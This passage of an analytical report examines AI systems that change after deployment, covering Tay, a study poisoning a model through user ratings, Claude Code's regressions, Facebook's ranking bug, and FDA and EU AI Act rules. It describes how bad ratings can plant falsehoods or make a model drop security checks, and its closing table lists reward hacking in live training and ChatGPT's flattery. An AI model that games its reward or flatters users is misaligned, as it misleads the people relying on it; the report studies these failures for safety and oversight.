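The argument about bug reports also assumes that users want the model to work well, and some don't. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter (Microsoft, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, 2016). The company advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Some users set out to make it offensive, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

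At least some of Tay's bad output involved no learning, although people often cite Tay as a system that learned bad behaviour from its users. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) reports that a user could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever followed. A locked model with the same feature would have repeated the same messages. Peter Lee, who headed Microsoft's research division, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one.

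Switching Tay off worked quickly, but not permanently. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter while testing it, and Tay posted about drugs before the company shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Like Knight's Power Peg, Tay could still be started by mistake after it was taken out of use.

Anyone could see Tay's offensive posts, but corrupted ratings could change a model with no visible sign until the next version came out. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model this way. The simulated attacker could choose what to ask and how to rate the answers, but could not write the answers or access the training system. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones, trained a small language model on the combined set, and then questioned it without the attacker's prompts.

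In one test, 200 of 2,000 ratings promoted a false claim about an invented animal. Given a choice between a true and a false statement, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% of the time afterward, depending on the attacker's method. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a firm that ran only such tests would have missed the problem.

The number of bad ratings mattered more than their share of the total. In a test with false financial news, 100 bad ratings had a clear effect. When the researchers mixed in 100 ordinary ratings for each bad one, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the bad ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If so, the billions of tokens in each of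 Cursor's updates would not by themselves protect its model. Honest users' ratings on the same subject might, so rarely discussed subjects would be the most exposed.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False facts mostly did not appear, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were bad, they turned up in only 16% of answers. With a different training method, the false claim about the animal appeared in 5% of open answers. More worrying for a coding assistant, 200 bad ratings led the model to leave out a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to teach it a new falsehood.

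The study shows that the attack can work in principle, but not that anyone has used it on Composer. The researchers used small, openly available models and could not test the safeguards that commercial firms may have. Cursor also relies on what people do with the code, such as whether they keep an edit, which takes more effort to fake than a click on a thumbs-up button.

A firm can limit how many ratings each account contributes. With a limit of five per update, an attacker who needed 100 would have to control 20 accounts. But if the model is updated every five hours, the limit resets 33 times a week, so a single account could contribute 165 ratings. The limit should cover weeks or months rather than a single update, in case small contributions add up. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), an earlier study of corrupted ratings, found another partial defence. Many firms first train a reward model on people's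 ratings and then use it to train the language model, and the attack was less effective when these two stages used separate data.

### How common the practice is

Few language models train continuously, though ranking models have done so for years. In September 2025, Jain wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid raters, and released a new model every few months. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that telling a chatbot it has done well does not change the model. It also quoted Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicting that "continual learning" would be solved satisfactorily within the year.

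Many firms learn from users more slowly. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, for example, describes repeated revisions to the models behind its Copilot coding assistant in response to developers' feedback. Cursor, now part of SpaceX, used trillions of tokens of recorded interactions to train Grok 4.5, which came out in July 2026. Its announcements of that model and its successors, including *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Introducing Grok 4.7*, describe long training runs before release and don't mention updates every few hours. Cassano described the live updates as an addition to ordinary training, so Cursor may still use them, at least for Composer.

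Several start-ups began selling the practice to other businesses in 2026:

- Datawizz (2026) turns customers' corrections and reopened support tickets into training data, and offers staged releases and checks against current traffic. Its customers decide how often to retrain.
- Trajectory adapts open models for each client and retrains them periodically on their failures, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). One client, Decagon, makes customer-service assistants, and Trajectory trains on conversations that the assistant had to hand over to a person.
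- Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* promises companies specialised models that keep learning from their work. The firm announced $110 million of funding in November.

These descriptions come mostly from the sellers. They show that investors are interested, but not how many models now learn this way. Researchers are also making the method easier to copy. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a system from Princeton University that updates a model while people use it. A second model scores each answer by what happens next, counting a repeated question as a sign that the user is dissatisfied.

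Demand for this kind of training may grow because some work is hard to simulate. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies are wasting their most valuable data by not training on live use. He notes that a firm can have a thousand copies of a model practise on the same piece of software, but Amazon would block a thousand copies that tried to practise on its checkout page.

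Outside programming, though, it is often harder to tell whether the model did a good job. A model trained for a single company also has far fewer users than Composer. A fault that affects one session in 1,000 would appear about 1,000 times a day in a service with a million daily sessions, but only about once every five days in a company with 200 daily sessions. If that company's model retrained every five hours, it would go through an average of about 24 versions between appearances of the fault.

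## Facebook's feed and Claude Code: failures that took weeks or months to trace

Facebook and Anthropic had enough users to see signs of trouble early, unlike a small company where a rare fault appears once every few days. They still took weeks or months to find the causes. Neither firm reported that a model had learned the error. Meta, which owns Facebook, blamed a software bug, and Anthropic blamed changes to the software around its model. Most of the outages in Google's study also had causes outside machine learning.

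### Facebook: a fault from 2019 that surfaced in October 2021

Facebook's News Feed *downranks* some posts, showing them to fewer people without deleting them. These include posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules and posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation.

The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on a leaked internal report, describes a failure of this safeguard. In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation. The feed was spreading posts from repeat offenders instead of holding them back, and views of those accounts' posts rose by as much as 30%. The surge died down after a few weeks, then returned several times. Facebook also failed to downrank probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

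The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, at least 21 months later. Containing it then took 131 to 161 days, depending on when in October the engineers noticed the surge. Similarly, the router counter that Knight moved in 2005 did no harm until 2012. Neither The Verge nor Meta explains what set off the Facebook fault.

Meta says it applied fixes quickly once it knew the cause, so most of the delay came from finding it. Intermittent faults are hard to trace because they stop by themselves. If engineers change a setting and the surge dies down a week later, they can't tell whether the change worked until the surge comes back. The fault's age also made it harder to find, because engineers tend to suspect the latest release. Rolling back to the previous month's version would have restored the same bug. Switching off downranking altogether would have made things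 worse by releasing every post it was still holding back.

The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Meta disputed the scale. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, coinciding with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. Meta told Protocol (*Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug*, 2022) that the bug affected very few views, because most posts are not eligible for downranking, and had no meaningful long-term effect. It said its other safeguards, such as fact-checking labels and deletion, had kept working.

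Both descriptions could be true. Half of all views may have passed through a ranking process that could fail, while few of those views were of posts that Facebook meant to downrank. If such posts normally get 0.5% of views, a 30% increase would raise their share to 0.65%. That change would hardly show in an overall average, but out of a billion daily views it would mean 1.5 million extra views of those posts.

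Outsiders could not check either version. Protocol points out that Meta had stopped accepting new users for CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to see which posts were popular. Meta's quarterly reports on harmful content don't explain why a category has grown, so readers could not tell whether a rise in violent posts came from the bug or from the war in Ukraine.

### Claude Code: three changes in seven weeks

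Claude Code is Anthropic's coding assistant and works much like Cursor's Composer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced weeks of complaints to three changes. None of them altered the underlying models or affected the API, through which other companies' software uses those models directly.

| Change | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
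| Lower reasoning setting | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The first change was a deliberate one to the default effort setting, which controls how much reasoning Claude writes out before it acts. Some users had waited so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly less capable work with much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

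The second was a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later step. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of its reasons, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers reach their usage limits sooner, because the software could no longer reuse stored parts of the conversation.

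The third change came with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Together with other prompt changes, these limits made Claude's code worse.

### Why the changes looked like one decline

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. The third began six days after Anthropic fixed the second. At least one of the three problems affected users on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, but different users had them at different times.

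A user who had manually set effort to high and finished each session in one sitting would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Someone who kept the default and left sessions open overnight would have seen Claude get worse on 4 March and again on 26 March. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but Claude would have kept forgetting things in that user's old sessions for three more days, so the fix would have seemed to fail.

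Averaging over all users makes these differences harder to see. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of sessions, the lower setting raises that rate by 1 percentage point, and the deletion bug raises it by 4 points in sessions that have been idle for over an hour.

| | High effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Session never idle for an hour | 2% | 3% |
| Session idle for over an hour | 6% | 7% |

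If 80% of sessions use medium effort and 10% have been idle, the overall complaint rate is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.2%, a modest rise with no obvious cause. Sorting the same complaints by effort and idle time reveals two separate faults. Among high-effort sessions, the fault affecting idle ones triples the complaint rate, from 2% to 6%.

In real data, people who choose high effort may have harder tasks, so they might complain more whatever the setting does. Randomly assigning the setting would remove that problem. The effects of several changes may also interact instead of simply adding up, as OpenAI suspected of the changes in its flattering update. Anthropic used *ablation* on the system prompt, removing one line at a time and rerunning the tests to see what each line did.

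### Why internal use and tests missed the faults

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in users' feedback. The problems did not appear in its staff's use of Claude Code, partly because many employees used a different version from the public one.

The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, but it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments then hindered the investigation. One affected how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

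Idle sessions were routine for some customers, although Anthropic describes them as a corner case. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) says he had 11 such sessions open and estimates that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test suite that starts every task in a new session would never test these older sessions.

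The instruction to be brief had gone through several weeks of internal testing with no sign of harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction immediately.

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Then, too, the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

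### An outside analysis of 6,852 sessions

In early April, before Anthropic had published the causes, a detailed analysis appeared on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, and the press credited her with the analysis. Ben Vanik (2026) also provides the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and says that Claude produced it from his own data.

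The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four software projects, recorded between 30 January and 1 April. Its main measure is the number of files Claude read per edit, which was 6.6 up to 12 February and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits made to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

These figures are good evidence that Claude Code was behaving differently in these projects, but much weaker evidence of why. Vanik ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and ten or more in March, on more projects, and the number of requests rose 80-fold. New kinds of work could change how many files Claude needs to read. The early sample is also small. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 14,900 in the later period.

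Vanik built a script that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" and forced Claude to keep working. He added each phrase after Claude had used it to avoid work, so the script could not have recorded such behaviour before he built it. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but for a fair comparison he would have had to run the finished script on the older sessions.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit less well. The data end two weeks before the instruction to be brief and cover only the first week of the deletion bug. Files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes.

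The analysis blamed shorter reasoning, which Anthropic had begun to hide from users. Using a code attached to each hidden passage, it estimated that reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He pointed to two other changes that could have shortened it: the lower default of early March and a feature, introduced on 9 February, that lets the model decide how long to reason. The February feature fits the timing of the early decline, though Anthropic did not count it among the three causes.

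Vanik answered that he still saw shallow reasoning after turning this feature off and setting effort to the maximum. If so, the lower default can't explain his results, because it affected only people who had not chosen a setting. He suspected Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high, but his own figures by hour of the day don't clearly support this, and Anthropic denies reducing quality to cope with demand. So part of the decline in his sessions remains unexplained.

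### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's first public explanations covered only part of the problem. When *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints in mid-April, Cherny was defending the lower setting as a response to feedback about cost, and said a pop-up had told users about it. That was true of the first change, but it left out the deletion bug, which had also affected users for 15 days. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some customers felt the company had blamed them for its own mistakes.

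The report of 23 April promised several changes:

- More staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model, with ablations to show what each line does. New tools will make prompt changes easier to review, and instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable will get a trial period, broader tests and a gradual release.
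- Anthropic's automated code reviewer will see more of the related code. When the company gave it that context, the reviewer found the deletion bug using Opus 4.7, but not using Opus 4.6.
- Anthropic will explain product decisions on a dedicated account on X and on GitHub.

Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits. The broader tests address the third change, since Anthropic found the drop as soon as it ran one of them. A gradual release would catch a bug like the deletion one only if it included old sessions and Anthropic examined them separately. The first change needed a different remedy, because tests had already shown the loss of quality and managers had misjudged how much users would mind.

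### Complaints, session logs and standard tests

Complaints can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest. Many of the AI services were still in development, which may explain some of the gap. Reports from people also had a lower false alarm rate, at 6.6% compared with 11.0% for the monitors.

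*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports a similar result from one AI agent system with 4,286 automated tests. The tests passed during most of its silent failures, and the best detector was a person who looked at the product as a user would. The developers began doing this for half an hour each week. They also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. This check found real faults but had two bugs of its own, one of which made it report a problem that didn't exist.

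Forum posts have not passed even the limited screening applied to the incidents in the cloud study, which someone had thought worth recording. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that complaints about declining models are often unfounded, although the one he was discussing was real and came from a faulty upgrade that lasted 56.5 hours. Chance alone produces many sincere complaints. Suppose each session has a 10% chance of going badly, and 100,000 people each have five sessions a week. About 860 of them will have at least three bad sessions that week even if nothing has changed. News coverage then encourages others to report their own bad sessions.

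A complaint is more useful if engineers can reproduce the problem. Cherny asked forum users to send the identifiers of bad sessions so that his team could check whether the sessions were within normal variation. Anthropic later said such reports and specific public examples had allowed it to find the faults.

Session logs record what the model did, whether or not anyone complained. A firm with logs from all its users could track the number of files read per edit for each version and setting, so its figures would not depend on one programmer's changing workload. But logs don't directly measure quality, since a model that reads fewer files may have become more efficient. Privacy rules also restrict what engineers may examine, though engineers could count file reads and edits without reading the code.

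Standard tests give the clearest comparison if they cover the fault and have enough questions. Marginlab, an outside group, tests Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. If the model normally solves half of them, chance can move the daily score about 14 percentage points up or down. Combining results from the four days when the instruction to be brief was in place would have reduced that margin to about 7 points, still more than twice the 3% drop that Anthropic found.

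Comparing two versions question by question makes a test more sensitive. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use only the questions on which the versions differ:

> share of differences that are losses = b ÷ (b + c)

Here *b* is the number of questions that only the old version gets right, and *c* is the number that only the new version gets right. If the new version is no worse, the share should be about half. Suppose the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 670. If we treat these as two separate scores, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But if the versions differ on 100 questions, with 65 losses and 35 gains, the share is 65%, which would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time. Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3% this way.

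Frequent testing produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would go off about 18 times a year with nothing wrong. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 online model services, where the same rate would produce about 227 false alarms a day. The researchers therefore flagged a change only if it was large both in absolute terms and compared with that service's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes in more than four months but could not confirm them, and two providers they asked declined to give details. This kind of monitor would also have missed all three of the Claude Code changes, because it checks the API rather than Claude Code itself.

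How much evidence a firm needs before it acts should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. When the first complaints arrived in March, Anthropic could have restored high effort for a random half of users and compared the two groups' feedback. If the complaints had been unfounded, the test would have meant some longer waits and more computing for a week or two.

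## US and EU rules for AI products that change after approval

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor choose which tests their new versions must pass. But a company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell medical software in the United States, and the European Union has adopted rules for AI in medicine, hiring, education and other sensitive fields. This kind of approval suits products that won't change much. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

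### Locking a model or letting it learn

Once a regulator has found a medical program safe, it can allow only the version it examined or let the program go on learning. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) calls this choice the "update problem". *When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) presents the same choice to business executives and asks how often a firm that locks its model should update it.

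If the model is locked, patients get the version the regulator examined. The same scan produces the same answer each time, so doctors can learn where the model tends to go wrong, and an investigator can rerun a disputed case. Retraining can also do harm, as when hospitals retrain a model on records that its alerts have altered.

But drift can make a locked model worse, as hospitals buy new scanners, doctors change treatments and new diseases appear. Patients from groups that were rare in the original training data may benefit most from new data. And if a maker already knows how to correct an error, the model keeps repeating it on new patients while the maker waits for permission.

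Which choice is safer depends largely on how fast someone notices a bad update. Suppose drift raises a locked model's error rate by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the maker replaces the model every two years. On average, its error rate is then 1.2 points above where it started. A second model retrains every month, which prevents the drift, but one update in 50 adds 10 points of error until someone catches it. If that takes *d* months:

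> average added error ≈ 1/50 × 10 × d = 0.2 × d percentage points

With these invented numbers, the learning model does better if its maker catches bad updates within six months, and worse if it takes longer.

Babic and colleagues argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the main risks. Drift affects both kinds, and either can be unstable, giving different results for two nearly identical patients. They want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on advance plans for future changes.

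They are right that locking a model doesn't make it safe, and the calculation above supports their case for monitoring. But monitoring depends on outcomes, so in the hospital example it would have revealed the faulty retraining only after more patients had died. A test on records from before the model's introduction could have stopped it. In BusinessDay's abridged version, the advice to executives is to do both, by trying a product in limited markets before selling it widely and then continuing to check that it behaves within appropriate limits.

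### The FDA's advance plans

The FDA chose advance plans, with monitoring as one part of them. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly let a maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Like the 2024 edition, it asks for three things:

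- **Description of modifications:** each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The 2024 edition also asks how often updates will come and whether software will install them automatically.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

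Developers must not be able to use the test data in training. The maker has to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must record this and not release the change.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original catches 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. If a retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms, and tests show it still catches at least 88% of episodes, the maker can release it without a new application but must update the labelling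 and tell users.

In the FDA's second scenario, the maker finds that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The model may well be better for patients, but the plan did not cover prediction or specify how to test it. With no agreed standard of evidence for the claim, the maker must file a new application.

Comparing each version with the original prevents a slow decline like the one in the Cursor example. If every update lowered the alarm's sensitivity by 1.5 points, each version would stay within 2 points of the one before it. But the second update would bring sensitivity down to 87%, which is 3 points below the original and outside the 2-point limit.

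Even a planned change can need a new application if the maker departs from the promised method. In another FDA example, a maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal, and the FDA can ask a court to order the devices seized or their sale stopped. Changes that the plan doesn't mention fall under the ordinary rules, which require only documentation for a minor change but an application for a significant one.

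The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated a locked model under an authorised plan, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used in training, and do no worse than the previous version in each subgroup.

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. But some makers may not intend to change their models in ways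 that need permission, so the share is probably higher among makers who could use a plan. For 17% of the plans, outsiders could find no description of how the maker would develop and test its updates.

The FDA gives little guidance on two problems from the earlier cases. Its 2024 edition lists dozens of questions for makers to consider, but only one is about rollbacks, and it covers just whether there will be a plan for one "if applicable". None is about whether the device's own alerts have changed the outcomes in its new training data.

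### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's duties on learning systems cover only *high-risk* systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education or migration, and others are parts of products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices.

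Most of these duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that would help firms comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to oversee the assessments (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

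Before selling a high-risk AI system, its maker must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". But if a system keeps learning, changes that the maker specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This rule resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan but is less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely the maker must define those changes.

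The FDA reviews a firm's plan for future changes before the device goes on sale. Under the EU Act, makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, so a firm could describe its future changes vaguely and no outsider would object until something went wrong.

The EU Act addresses feedback loops more explicitly than the FDA's guidance does. Article 15 requires makers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs "influencing input for future operations". A hospital model that the maker locks and replaces once a year may fall outside that wording, because it doesn't learn while in use. Article 10, on training data, fills much of this gap by requiring makers to examine the data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

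Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state. Such a button would have helped Knight's engineers. But people must still recognise the problem and act, whereas the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have automatic limits. Article 14 also covers only a system's operation and doesn't mention training. If one hospital stops its copy, the maker may still be training the next version on data from that copy's mistakes.

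Under Article 72, makers must actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This comes closest to what Babic and colleagues asked for. How demanding the requirement will be depends partly on guidance the European Commission must publish, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

If a maker has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct the system, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. A withdrawal stops new customers from getting the system, while a recall takes it out of use for existing ones. Article 20 could shorten the time to contain, but it has no effect until the maker suspects a fault. The time to detect therefore depends on the monitoring under Article 72.

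### A model updated every five hours

Neither regime covers most of the fast-learning systems in the earlier cases. Cursor's coding assistant, for example, is not a medical device, and programming is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, though the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. But suppose the maker of the intensive-care alarm wanted to release a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, or about 1,750 a year.

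In principle, the FDA's guidance allows software to update itself automatically, even continuously, and suggests that makers set boundaries on what those updates can change. But an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported.

Getting enough evidence for each version would be difficult. To show that a model is within 2 points of 90% sensitivity, with a 2.5% chance of passing one that is really at 88% and an 80% chance of passing one that is really at 90%, the maker needs roughly this many episodes:

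> (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,760 unstable episodes

Few makers could collect 1,760 new episodes every five hours. If they reused the same episodes for hundreds of releases, developers might learn what passes that particular test, a risk the FDA asks them to guard against. Even with new episodes each time, about 44 of the year's 1,750 versions would pass by chance if all of them were really at 88%.

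*Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms* also points out that statistical tests of this kind control the rate of wrong approvals only if the data don't change over time. But a change in the data is often the reason for updating the model.

The EU's rules would allow 1,750 updates a year without a new conformity assessment if the maker had fixed the range of changes in advance. Every version would still have to comply with the Act. The deadlines for reporting incidents, in Article 73, are long compared with a five-hour cycle. They run from the moment the maker becomes aware of the incident:

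| Type of incident | Latest time to report | Versions released in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 |
| A death | 10 days | 48 |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 9 or 10 |

These deadlines are outer limits, and a maker must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. Makers of medical devices report most incidents under separate rules. Article 73 also requires the maker to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But routine updates also change a model on a five-hour cycle, so by the time someone connects a death to the system, the version responsible may be dozens of releases old. The maker therefore needs to keep every checkpoint and record which one made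 each decision.

A simpler solution is to separate training from release. The maker could train a candidate every five hours but release only one tested version a month, after about 146 rounds of training. That would satisfy either set of rules more easily, though the released model would be somewhat less up to date. It would also allow more time to detect faults. In the earlier comparison of locked and learning models, a maker with monthly updates had six months to catch a bad update. If updates came every five hours and each were as risky, it would have about 30 hours. Small updates are probably less risky than large ones, but each would have to be 1/146 as risky to give the maker the same six months.

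### Too slow for makers, too weak for patients

Makers' main complaint about approval is delay. A white paper from SAGES, an American surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients (*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*). Even a good plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, but much of the value of learning from new data comes from unforeseen ones, as with the alarm that began to predict instability. European lawmakers accepted that the Act had proved more burdensome than expected and gave this as a reason for amending it.

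Others think the American rules are too weak once a device is on sale. The Congressional Research Service reports that some have called for the FDA to have new powers to monitor AI devices in use. Congress has told the FDA to report on what legal changes it would need to do this, and the FDA has asked for public comment on how to measure performance in practice. Opponents say the FDA's existing powers are flexible enough.

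The evidence on recalls favours closer monitoring, especially soon after authorisation. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty were involved in 182 recall events, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The faults behind these early recalls had got past the initial review, although some may have been caught early because makers were watching new products closely.

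A second concern is that the original version may never have been tested for clinical benefit. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. A change plan can show that an update is as accurate as the original, but that doesn't show the update helps patients if nobody has tested whether the original did.

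The EU AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for jobs or school places, will apply 16 months later than lawmakers first planned. Article 111 exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly, which the Act's preamble equates with a substantial modification. Further learning might end an older system's exemption, because the system has had no conformity assessment at which its maker could have specified future changes in advance. A maker that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has a reason to stop its model from learning, even if the model is becoming out of date.

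## What detected and contained the errors across the cases

The table lists the real failures from the earlier sections by date. "Unknown" means that the public accounts do not give the figure.

| Failure | How the error spread | First signal | Time to detect | Time to contain | Containment step | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Repetition | 97 automated emails before trading opened | Probably minutes | Most of 45 minutes | Stopped the router | Most of the trades |
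| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Repetition, prompted by users | Offensive public posts | Unknown | Under 24 hours, including detection | Switched the bot off | Posts people had already read |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Repetition, with results months behind | Unknown | Unknown, probably months | Unknown, and longer than the closure | Stopped making offers | Thousands of purchases |
| Facebook's feed, 2021–22 | Repetition | A surge of misinformation | Unknown (the bug dated from 2019) | 131 to 161 days | Fixed the bug | Views of harmful posts |
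| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | A reward signal, then repetition | Testers' unease before release | About 3 days | About 2 days | New prompt, then rollback | Advice already given |
| GPT-5's goblins, 2025–26 | Inheritance | Complaints about an overfamiliar tone | About 4 months | Incomplete after 6 weeks | Withdrew the personality and reward, filtered data, added an instruction | Part of GPT-5.5's training |
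| Composer's broken commands, 2026 | Reward hacking in live training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Counted them as failures | Users' wasted time |
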